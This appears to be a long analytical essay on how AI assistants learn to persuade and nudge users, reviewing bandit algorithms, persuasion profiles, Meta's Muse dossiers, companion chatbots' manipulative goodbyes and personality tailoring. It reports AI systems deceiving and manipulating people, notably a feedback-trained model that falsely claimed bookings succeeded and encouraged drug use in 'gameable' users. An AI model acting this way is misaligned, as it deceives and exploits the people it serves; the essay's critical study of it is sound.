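The assistant now favours the plan reminder over the guilt message. With these numbers, though, the guilt message ranks first until λ passes 5/8, so if designers decide that a regretted message cancels half a walk (λ = 1/2), their assistant will still mostly send guilt messages. Data about the user can't settle what λ should be, because someone has to decide how much a person's resentment matters compared with their exercise.

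Regret is also harder to measure than walking. The assistant has to wait for it and then ask, and the users who most resent the messages may have stopped answering. If the assistant counts their silence as no regret, its count will be too low. And a user who has come to believe that they deserve the scolding won't report any regret. Sunstein admitted to the same problem with preferences that a nudge has produced.

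*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) presents a learning algorithm for a follow-up study of a health app, which researchers planned to give to 96 sedentary, overweight adults for a year. The algorithm learns separately for each participant. It accounts for the delayed effects of messages through a "dosage variable", which the researchers defined in advance to represent the burden of the messages a person has received. In simulations based on the first HeartSteps trial, the algorithm did better than a Thompson sampling bandit.

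A person can be tired of messages they were glad to get at the time, so burden is not the same as regret. Still, the burden variable can lead the software to hold back a message that would probably work today. *Personalized HeartSteps* also suggests sending fewer messages when there isn't enough evidence that they help.

### Persuasion profiles

By this stage the assistant's counts describe the user as much as they describe the messages. Kaptein and Eckles (2010), in *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, call such a record a persuasion profile, which they define as a collection of the expected effects of different influence strategies on one person. The strategies are general kinds of appeal, such as citing an expert or warning that something is running out, and each can be worded in many ways.

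Kaptein and Eckles distinguish software that adapts its ends from software that adapts its means. A music service adapts the end when it picks a song to suit a listener. An online bookshop adapts the means if it shows everyone the same book but tells some customers that experts recommend it and others that it is almost sold out. Both statements may be true. Salespeople have long done this, and in another of the paper's examples, a used-car dealer tells one customer that friends would admire a wreck and tells the next that the same car is one of the safest on the road.

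Kaptein and Eckles expect a profile of which appeals work on a person to be useful far from where a company collected it, and they suggest that a market in such profiles could develop. Knowing that someone does what experts tell them could help to sell them novels, exercise or a political candidate, whereas knowing which novels they like is little help in coaching them to exercise. Their idea, which was still an untested proposal in 2010, allows an appeal to work better in some settings than in others, as long as the difference between this person's response and the average person's stays fairly stable. If they are right, a user who lets an assistant learn how to get them out for a walk is also helping it learn how to sell them things.

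Profiling of this kind is also hard to notice. A bookshop gains by telling you that it picked a book for you, but not by telling you that it mentioned experts because you tend to defer to them. Many of these appeals work partly because people respond without much thought, so Kaptein and Eckles expect disclosure to make people think harder and resist more.

They also describe a conflict of interest that users could hardly detect. A learning system sometimes sends a message other than the one it predicts will work best, to gather more data. If the company values the user's profile for other purposes, it has a reason to make the system do this more often than the user's goal requires. An exercise coach could send someone a second-rate message because their response would make their profile more valuable to a buyer.

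Kaptein and Eckles think that failing to adapt prompts to a person can be an ethical mistake. Their example is John, an invented user who has disliked authority all his life. His digital coach keeps passing on recommendations from a doctor, and after three weeks he is exercising less than before. The designers could have predicted that some users would react like this. The example is a fair argument against banning profiling outright, but it doesn't show that the coach needs a lasting, transferable record of John's weaknesses, since it could have asked him whether he wanted to hear from the doctor.

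*Personalizing persuasive technologies* explains that designers can build profiles from questionnaires or from behaviour. In *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, Kaptein and van Halteren (2012) tested profiles built from behaviour on 1,129 users of a commercial exercise programme. The users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to get feedback. Anyone who hadn't connected it for three days got an email reminder, and another after six days. Each email was either plain or included a sentence appealing to scarcity, to authority or to what other people do. An email counted as a success if the user connected the monitor within 24 hours of opening the message.

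Kaptein and van Halteren used the same beta distributions and random draws as in the walking example, but their method can start from a prior based on other people. If a message works on a share μ of people in general, and the designers give that figure the weight of *M* messages, then after *k* successes in *n* attempts the estimate for one person is:

estimate = (*k* + *M*μ) / (*n* + *M*)

Suppose a message works on 70 percent of people but has worked on this user only 6 times out of 20. If *M* is 20, the estimate is (6 + 14)/40, or 50 percent. A new user has no record, so the software starts them at 70 percent, and experience with earlier users can therefore shape the first message a new user receives. Kaptein and van Halteren had no such experience before the trial, so they set the starting estimates by hand, guided by a questionnaire about the messages.

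Kaptein and van Halteren randomly assigned users to plain reminders, appeals to authority (which had scored best in the questionnaire), a random mixture of all the messages, or the learning system. The plain reminder had the highest overall success rate, at 28.5 percent, against 26.3 percent for the learning system, though the differences among the four groups were not statistically significant. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that adapting to users makes reminders more effective.

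Every kind of reminder became less effective as users received more of them, but the learning system's reminders declined more slowly than the plain ones or the appeals to authority. They did not decline significantly more slowly than the random mixture, so some or all of the benefit may have come from variety, which doesn't require profiling users. Fewer users dropped out with the learning system than with plain reminders (18.9 percent against 25.1 percent), but that difference could be due to chance.

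### Profiles in plain text

The emails in that trial had seven possible versions, all written in advance. A language model can write a new message every time and base it on anything it has stored about the user. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026) surveys how companies use language models to write phone notifications. One online shop's system chose among appeals to urgency, value, novelty and other people's choices based on users' past responses, and its notifications got 12.5 percent more clicks. In another system, a language model wrote several candidates and a second model ranked them, partly by predicted clicks.

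Agrawal warns against comparing such figures directly, because the companies measured against different baselines. Gains were 8 to 14.5 percent over fixed templates, but only 1 to 2.5 percent over templates the companies had already refined. Language models mainly help by supplying new wording, which matters because most messages soon lose their effect.

*Nudging Using Autonomous Agents* (Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov, 2024), a position paper with no experiment, describes how a phone could infer a person's likely biases from the sites they visit, how quickly they answer messages and the mood of what they type. A learning algorithm could then try out nudges at different times of day and keep the ones that worked. The paper calls this a hypernudge, meaning a nudge that is personal and continuously updated. Two years later, Meta's assistant Muse was doing some of these things in writing.

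For TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Harry Booth examined the internal instructions Meta gives Muse. Every hour, Muse updates dossiers on its user and on the people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The dossiers record how the user met these people, what interests they share, what they have quarrelled about, and the "tensions and alliances" in the group. Muse had about 4 million users at the time, but its dossiers also cover many people who have never used it.

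Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night. Its instructions are to infer the user's goals, including ones they "have not said out loud", and to identify which kinds of prompt work best on that user. Booth found this example in one of the instructions: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

That ten-word sentence is a persuasion profile. It covers both timing and tailoring, and a language model can act on it the next evening without a bandit algorithm. The user can read it too, which would be hard to do with the parameters of a statistical model. But it leaves out information that the formulas include, such as the number of nudges it is based on, so a model could write it after nudges happened to work on three evenings and then treat it as fact. "Responds better" could mean that the user reads the message, does what it suggests or is glad of it. The sentence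 also doesn't show whether the user is receptive at 10 PM or too tired to say no.

It is also only an example, which shows what kind of observation Meta wants Muse to make but not how often Muse makes one or how much its messages change what people do. Booth's evidence is about the instructions, and nobody has published a trial of Muse's nudges like the one for HeartSteps.

What Muse learns about one user can also affect others. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and Meta says that no one else's agent can access it. Yet according to the instructions, Muse agents "teach each other through shared lessons", which can include when nudges are most persuasive. The agents are supposed to remove names and other identifying details first. A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and doesn't pass them directly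 between users' machines.

Removing names protects the privacy of the person whose evening behavior the assistant learned from, but it doesn't protect the next user, because the assistant has already learned which prompts tend to work on other people.

Meta did not dispute Booth's findings. Its spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters most to people so that it can be helpful, and that users decide how much access it gets and can tell it to forget specific things. Meta also says it doesn't share the data with its advertising system. It plans to offer encryption that would keep even Meta from reading a user's Muse data, but hadn't done so when the article appeared.

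Users can open the files through Muse's file browser or ask for a copy. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, wrote that Meta wants people to be able to see what Muse writes while it works out how to serve them better. Most recommendation systems offer less access, and this access made Booth's reporting possible. Booth doubts that most users know the files exist.

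By contrast, if a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to mention this. It is also instructed to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases, and never to call itself an AI in voice mode. An assistant can probably get people to do things more easily if they think of it as a friend, whatever its files contain.

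### Training a model on users' approval

Muse's notes about a user stay outside the language model, where the user can read or delete them. A company can also use people's responses to retrain the model itself. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines the effects of training a model with a user's thumbs up as the reward.

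The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked with users simulated by other language models. The researchers trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process. They did this in four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

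Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When the booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users it had made the booking, because users who heard about an error gave poor ratings. It also learned to talk them out of the trip. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, because simulated users who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this last set-up is unrealistic.

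In their most important experiment, which used the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2 percent of users "gameable", meaning that these users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Background descriptions made these users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98 percent seemed independent. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, giving proper advice to nearly everyone but encouraging the gameable users in things like drug use. When the researchers gave it two users who differed only in these character traits, it gave them opposite advice. The targeting also appeared when the researchers didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

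The guilt message on the low evening followed the same pattern, except that the assistant singled out evenings rather than people. A model rewarded for approval scores highest when it treats each kind of user in the way that kind will approve of, and for a small minority that meant harming them. This targeting also makes the problem easy to miss. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored the same as the original model.

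Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the total, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, this stopped the lies but left the model steering people away from booking, which is harder to detect. A company that screens out openly manipulative prompts could likewise be left with subtler ones.

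The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so this isn't good evidence of intent. But it means a company can't approve a prompt just because the assistant gives a caring reason for sending it.

These models were much weaker than current assistants, and the simulated users approved of harmful advice because the researchers had designed them to. The experiments therefore don't measure how many real people would reward a model for harming them, but they do show that a small number can be enough to teach a model this behaviour. Several of Google's Gemma 2 models behaved similarly, including one about three times the size of the Llama model. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues found in a separate study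 with real people that training on human ratings could lead models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid workers who rate its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. An assistant's users, however, supply both the ratings and the personal details. In the therapy experiment, a short description of someone's character was enough for the model to single them out.

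## Timing: a receptive moment or a vulnerable one

A person's character changes slowly, but how easy they are to persuade can change a lot within an hour. A reminder that gets someone out for a walk at six may only irritate them at seven, when they are cooking. Health programmes use data to look for moments when a message will help, but a seller can use the same data to look for moments when a customer is least likely to say no.

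### Needing help and being able to use it

*Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* defines a state of vulnerability as a time when someone is at risk of a bad outcome, such as going back to gambling, and a state of receptivity as a time when they are able or willing to take in support and use it. People are often in one state without the other. A smoker in the middle of a family argument may be about to light up but in no state to read advice. On a quiet Sunday, the same smoker might be happy to read it but not need it.

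*Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)*, the plan for a walking study, adds that the person must have an opportunity to act. Someone who has sat at a desk all day, has half an hour free and doesn't mind hearing from the app would qualify.

The simplest way to find out whether people are receptive is to ask them. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* describes a two-week test of a chatbot for older adults affected by cognitive decline. When an answer showed that someone needed support, the chatbot asked whether they felt able and willing to do the activity later that day. It made a suggestion, such as a 30-minute walk, only if they said yes, and in the evening it asked whether they had done it.

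Most software guesses instead, and it has more data about need than about receptivity. According to *Just-in-Time Adaptive Mechanisms of Popular Mobile Apps for Individuals With Depression*, most of the measurements these apps take could reveal vulnerability but not receptivity. Bad guesses are common even in research. In the pilot trial *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Improving Physical Activity in Adults*, participants said they would do the suggested activity in response to about a third of the prompts and mostly answered the rest with "not now, maybe later". No more than a quarter of participants thought the timing was appropriate.

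This gap also matters for manipulation, because software that can tell only when someone is struggling may have all the information it needs to sell them something, even though it lacks some of what it needs to help them.

A vulnerable moment can sometimes be a good time for a prompt, though. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* suggests that a prompt to seek support from other people may suit a receptive moment, while a breathing exercise might help more in acute distress. The paper doesn't settle whether software should wait for receptivity at all.

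### The doughnut text

In *Digital Market Manipulation*, the legal scholar Calo (2014) imagined someone trying not to snack between meals who gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop exactly when they are least likely to resist.

Calo was extending an idea from two other legal scholars, Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that companies would exploit known weaknesses in how people decide, for example by charging $9.99 because it looks closer to $9 than to $10. Calo calls this "nudging for profit". A price tag works the same way on everybody at any hour, but a company that deals with people through their phones can record what each person does and choose when to approach them.

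American regulators have long treated door-to-door selling as a special case for a similar reason. The customer hasn't decided to go shopping, so they haven't had a chance to start thinking critically, and they can't easily end the conversation without being rude. For people who carry a phone all day, Calo writes, "an offer is always an algorithm away". A proactive assistant's prompts also arrive uninvited, though people can ignore a notification more easily than someone on the doorstep.

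Calo describes how a company might find the right moment to make an offer. It would first model what a rational customer would do, then search millions of transactions for cases where people did something else. It would identify the conditions that tend to accompany these lapses and make its offer when they recur. Modeling rational behavior is difficult, because what is rational for a young investor may not be for an old one. But the company could skip that step and look for occasions when a particular customer behaved unusually and the company profited.

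An AI assistant could use a pattern in people's behaviour without any model of its cause. If people paid more for silver jewellery after a power cut, a jeweller could use that pattern without knowing the psychology behind it. Similarly, a bandit algorithm can learn to send guilt-inducing messages on evenings when a user feels low, without any concept of guilt.

On this view, people who usually look after their own interests may be vulnerable "for a short window", as well as groups such as children or the very old. This might happen at the end of a long day, perhaps when a source they trust tells them that something is running out. Calo's account of tired customers relies partly on research suggesting that willpower runs down as people make decisions. The argument would hold even if that research were wrong, because a company can use a pattern in its sales data without knowing what causes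 it.

Good salespeople have always sensed when a customer is weakening, but Calo argues that a salesperson can do this with only one customer at a time and on little information. Mass advertising reaches millions but treats them much alike. Software combines advertising's reach with a salesperson's personal attention. Calo also accepts that companies often use personal data to please people, and wants courts and regulators to step in only where the company's interests clearly diverge from the customer's.

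That limit is easy to apply to the doughnut shop but harder to apply to an assistant. The assistant's maker and the user both want the user to walk, but their interests diverge when the maker wants the user to renew a subscription or stop at a café.

Much of this was speculation in 2014, as Calo acknowledged. One of his real examples was a marketing study that purported to show that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products during these "prime vulnerability moments". The study's advice was based on women in general and did not identify when a particular woman felt bad.

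### Advertising and teenagers' moods

The best-known allegation that a company did know concerns Facebook. *Facebook denies allegations it let brands target teens based psychological insights* (Stewart, 2017) describes a story in The Australian about a leaked internal document. The newspaper alleged that the document showed how Facebook could "exploit the moods and insecurities of teenagers" to benefit advertisers.

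Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the premise misleading and said the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". According to Facebook, an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. Facebook said the data were anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target ads, but admitted that the research hadn't gone through its usual review.

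Eight years later a former employee contradicted this. Wynn-Williams (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, told a US Senate subcommittee that "emotional targeting" was widespread throughout her time at the company, which she joined in 2011. She said Meta worked out people's emotional states from posts they had written or deleted, photos, private conversations and data bought from brokers, then sold advertisers access to teenagers in a fragile state. Senator Grassley (2025) repeated one of her examples in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, writing that if a girl took down a selfie, advertisers would target her with beauty products and weight-loss supplements.

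In his letter, Grassley says that Meta has consistently answered these allegations by pointing to its 2017 statement, which he says appears misleading. He quotes internal messages about how to respond to The Australian. Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by "insecurity or how someone is feeling". The deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

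The exchange is damaging because it suggests senior staff didn't think they could honestly deny the practice. It doesn't show how often it happened, or whether any advertiser asked for unhappy teenagers. The documents Wynn-Williams cites are weaker evidence. One is a patent for inferring personality, including emotional stability, a lasting trait rather than a mood. Another is a guide for advertisers on how to "tap into emotions", which advertisers did long before Facebook. Grassley asked Meta for its communications with advertisers about targeting by emotional state, which could answer more of these questions.

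Meta's denial also covers only the tools the company offers to advertisers. A system that shows each ad when people are most likely to click could end up reaching teenagers on bad days without any such tool.

### What chatbots reply to a goodbye

The evidence is firmer for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users often tell these chatbots when they are about to leave, so the chatbots don't have to infer it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 11 to 23 percent of conversations across three datasets. In some groups of long conversations, the share was more than half.

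They then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, they judged 37.4 percent of the replies manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The most common kind of manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

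De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some companies actively exploit the moment when users leave. The companies have a motive, since they make money from keeping people on the app, but we can't tell from the replies alone whether anyone planned them. Several of these apps host characters that users created, and a language model playing a possessive lover may produce a clingy goodbye because that is how such characters talk. But Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies, and the others had plenty of chances to notice them.

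To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, most of them taken from the apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the replies, imagined it came from an app they used, and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

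| Jessie's reply | Average time after the goodbye | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 seconds | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 seconds | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Physical restraint | 63.3 seconds | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 55.1 seconds | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 43.1 seconds | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Needy appeal | 41.7 seconds | 0.93 | 70.0 |

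The needy appeal ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") more than doubled the time people stayed, but guilt doesn't seem to be the reason. It explained none of the effects, perhaps because people feel they owe little to a chatbot they have used for only 15 minutes. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, as some wrote back to complain, but it didn't explain why they stayed longer.

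The most effective reply was much milder: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People stayed about six times as long as after a neutral goodbye. (The "up to 14×" in the paper's summary isn't about time.) Some of this is unsurprising, since anyone who hears that sentence will wait for the one more thing, and the participants had said goodbye because the experiment told them to. They also stayed only a minute and a half. But a second experiment found the same pattern after only five minutes of chat, and the reply made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

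The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent answered politely. One person offered to come back after eight that evening, even though the chatbot, Jessie, had just written that it grabbed them by the arm. So the feeling that it is rude to leave, a known problem in door-to-door sales, applies at least partly to chatbots.

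The last column of the table is the most worrying for assistants that learn from users' responses. The needy and controlling replies made people want to quit the app, but the appeal to curiosity did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that penalised its assistant for every cancelled subscription would probably teach it to drop the needy and controlling replies but keep appealing to curiosity. Some laws now require chatbots to suggest breaks, but these reminders won't help much if the chatbot then makes it hard to leave.

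### A test for the moment

A reasonable test of timing is whether the person can judge the suggestion at least as well at that moment as they usually can. Judging it means understanding it, weighing the reasons for and against it, and deciding in light of what they want. Because the test compares people with their usual selves, they don't have to be perfectly calm or rational before an assistant may write to them.

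The share of prompts a person accepts can't show whether they are receptive or vulnerable at that moment. Suppose an assistant sends someone 20 suggestions at noon and 20 at ten at night. Each time, ten are good, meaning the person would endorse them the next morning, and ten are bad. At noon the person accepts five good suggestions and one bad one. At night they accept seven good ones and six bad ones. A system rewarded for acceptances will favor prompts at night, because it gets 13 acceptances then and only 6 at noon. But the person was telling good suggestions from bad at noon, and at night they accepted both at almost the same rate.

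A company could run this comparison by asking people later which suggestions they were glad to have received. The answers would be imperfect, because people tend to approve of what they have already done, but they would be better evidence than how many suggestions people accepted.

The calendar reminder, version 2 of the walking prompt, passes easily because a free half-hour gives the user time to think about the suggestion as well as to walk. The calendar may be wrong, or the free half-hour may follow a dreadful meeting. The reminder is then badly timed, but the assistant didn't seek out a moment when the user would find it harder to refuse.

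Version 4, the guilt message on a low evening, fails, but not because of the low mood alone. Someone who is sad can usually judge whether to go for a walk, and might welcome the suggestion. They are likely to be much worse at judging the claim that they are letting themselves down again, because on a bad evening it feels true whether or not it is. The invented figures for the bandit algorithm fit this reading, since the plain plan reminder did equally well on both kinds of evening and the guilt message did far better on the low ones.

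The farewell replies show that a prompt can pass the test for timing and still be manipulative because of its wording. A person saying goodbye may be thinking clearly, but "one more thing" withholds what they would need to know to decide whether to stay. "Before you go, it's about to rain" comes at the same moment but gives them useful information.

### The craving hour

The test sometimes seems to give the wrong answer. Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them quit smoking and says the hour after dinner is the worst. One evening the assistant infers from their messages that they have a strong craving, and suggests a ten-minute breathing exercise. A craving makes it harder to weigh anything up, so by the test this is a bad time for the suggestion. But if the assistant waits until the next morning, when the person is calm, they may already have smoked.

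Addiction researchers aim for such moments. A University of Michigan project on quitting smoking describes offering help based on both the smoker's risk of a lapse and their ability and willingness to use that help. The programme in *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* sends support without waiting for people to ask, because cravings are thought to be one trigger for gambling.

A shop selling e-cigarettes could detect the same craving and send a discount code in the same minute. The smoker's judgement would be equally impaired in both cases, so that can't explain the difference between the two messages. Part of the difference is that the shop wants something the smoker doesn't, as Calo would point out. But the smoker also asked the assistant, while they could think clearly, to help them through these hours. That earlier consent seems to matter more here than whether the smoker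 is calm when the message arrives.

The test therefore needs an exception. A prompt may come when a person's judgement is weaker if they agreed to such prompts while their judgement was sound. A company can't rely on permission it requested in the middle of a craving, or just after a tearful conversation, because the person's judgement was weaker then too.

This kind of consent is narrow. The smoker agreed to get help with quitting, but didn't agree to let the assistant use the same signal to advertise a partner's nicotine gum. The user in version 4 asked for help with walking, but never asked the assistant to scold them when they were low. Some people might ask for that because they know harsh words get them moving, and then it would be hard to object to the timing.

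The right response is less clear if the smoker replies, "Leave me alone, I want a cigarette." When calm, they asked for help at exactly this point, and they might be annoyed the next day that the assistant gave up so easily. But they asked it to write to them during a craving, and unless they also asked it to persist, it should take no for an answer.

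## Tailoring to personality: what it achieves and when it exploits

Unlike a craving, a tendency to worry will probably still be there next year. Psychologists call such lasting differences between people traits, and an assistant that knew a user's traits could tailor every prompt to them. To get two people walking, it might send a weekly schedule to the one who likes to plan and a warning about heart attacks to the one who frightens easily. Both prompts might work. Most people would be glad of the schedule but would object to the warning if they knew why they had received it.

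### Measuring a trait

The five-factor model, or Big Five, describes a personality by its position on five scales rather than sorting people into types. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers thoroughness and self-discipline, and extraversion covers sociability. Agreeableness covers trust and consideration for others, and neuroticism covers the tendency to worry and get upset.

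Psychologists usually measure the traits with a questionnaire. In the BFI-10, a very short one, people rate two statements for each trait from 1 to 5. For neuroticism these are "gets nervous easily" and "is relaxed, handles stress well". The second counts in reverse, so the scorer subtracts its rating from 6. Someone who gives the first statement a 4 and the second a 2 has a neuroticism score of (4 + (6 − 2)) / 2 = 4.

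A developer can try to get the same scores without a questionnaire by asking a language model to rate each trait from something the person wrote or said. Researchers check these ratings by their correlation (*r*) with the questionnaire scores. An *r* of 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and an *r* of 0 means they have no linear relation.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested this on interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings of conscientiousness. A Llama model's neuroticism ratings had a correlation of −0.10, slightly worse than chance. Yet the ratings hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test on the same transcripts, so a company that checked only for consistency would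 think its profiles were good.

Models do better when they can ask questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Matšenas, Lello and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short chats with each participant, on subjects such as how they had handled a recent mistake. A separate model then rated the transcripts. The correlations between its ratings and participants' scores on a 50-statement questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, with 0.44 for neuroticism. Only 33 people took part, so the true correlation for neuroticism could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), which reviews earlier attempts, lists several correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 and one set of results that were mostly null or negative.

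It is easier to see what these numbers mean for an assistant that only wants to sort its users into a more anxious half and a calmer half. If the ratings and the true scores jointly follow a normal distribution, the share of users it puts in the correct half is:

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

| Correlation | Example | Users in the correct half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tossing a coin | 50% |
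| 0.25 | Conscientiousness, from interviews | 58% |
| 0.44 | Neuroticism, from guided chats | 65% |
| 0.58 | Extraversion, from guided chats | 70% |

Even after 20 chats designed to reveal personality, the assistant would misjudge whether about a third of its users were above or below the median for anxiety.

### What an assistant knows without a score

An assistant may not need a personality score, because its memory of a user may already contain psychological information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries donated by 80 users. About half contained psychological information, such as the user's goals, beliefs or feelings, though this figure is approximate because a language model classified the entries. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the entries without an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports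 a share of 95 percent for 7,051 memory updates.

Dash and colleagues describe one entry recording that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". This is more useful than a 4 out of 5 for neuroticism, whether for helping the person or frightening them, because it identifies what they fear. Such entries also take little inference, since 84 percent came directly from what users had told ChatGPT. So although the weak correlations show that models are poor at scoring personality, assistants may still have a lot of information about their users' weak points.

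An assistant can also use a rough profile to guess more about a person. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) reports that language models given only a person's Big Five answers could predict their answers on other psychological scales. The models first turned the answers into a short description of the person and then reasoned from it. They did best at capturing how traits go together across many people, which is easier than judging one person accurately. Still, someone who tells an assistant that they are tidy and shy may be revealing more than they intended.

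### Whether tailoring adds influence

The first experiments with language models suggested that tailoring messages to personality can make them more persuasive. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's psychological profiles. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the matched messages, on topics including exercise, the environment and giving to charity, had significantly more influence than the others. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that the results were clearest for openness and extraversion.

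Much of this evidence is about how persuasive people found a message, which doesn't reliably predict what they do next. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on conversations about charity, in which researchers varied how emotional the AI's language was and what personality it expressed. This changed how much people trusted the AI and empathised with it, but didn't consistently change whether they donated.

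Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured changes of opinion in 900 people who debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64 percent of the time, leaving out ties. Without them, its advantage over people was not statistically significant. These two results don't prove that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive, because a significant result and a non-significant one can differ by chance.

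Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared tailored and untailored messages. They gave GPT-4 demographic and political details about more than 8,500 people and had it write political messages. The messages changed people's views, but the tailored ones did no better overall than the untailored ones.

The largest test came a year later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a statement before and afterwards, on a 100-point scale. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

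- They put the person's initial rating, and the person's written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with the participants' views and nine demographic and political facts about them.
- They used a second model, trained on the same kinds of personal data, to pick whichever reply it predicted would persuade this person most.

On average, tailoring moved people 0.43 points further than the same approach without personal data (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no tailoring method added a full point. The gain was small, but the sample was so large that it is unlikely to be a fluke. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much as tailoring. Prompts based on moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling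 the model to be persuasive.

A study by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) in *Dialogues on Democracy* suggests why. In two experiments, an AI talked with a total of 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Every AI fact-check answered the particular claim the person had made, and in one version the AI also tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both versions reduced people's confidence in their claims, with no significant difference between them. Answering what someone has just said may already achieve most of the persuasive effect that using a profile could.

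Participants in the British experiments exchanged seven turns with the model on average, so even the "untailored" model could adapt to what they wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what stored information added to that. A one-line notification has no conversation to adapt to and no room for 25 facts, so tailoring could matter more there. The models in these experiments also lacked the months of private conversations that an assistant can draw on.

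### What newer models add

Models have become more persuasive since then. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems won reliably, even when the experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Their advantage seems to come mainly from producing more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

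The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers two years of such research, with dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. It reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Those studies probably include the British experiments and the contests with experts, since institute staff worked on both, so the review shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

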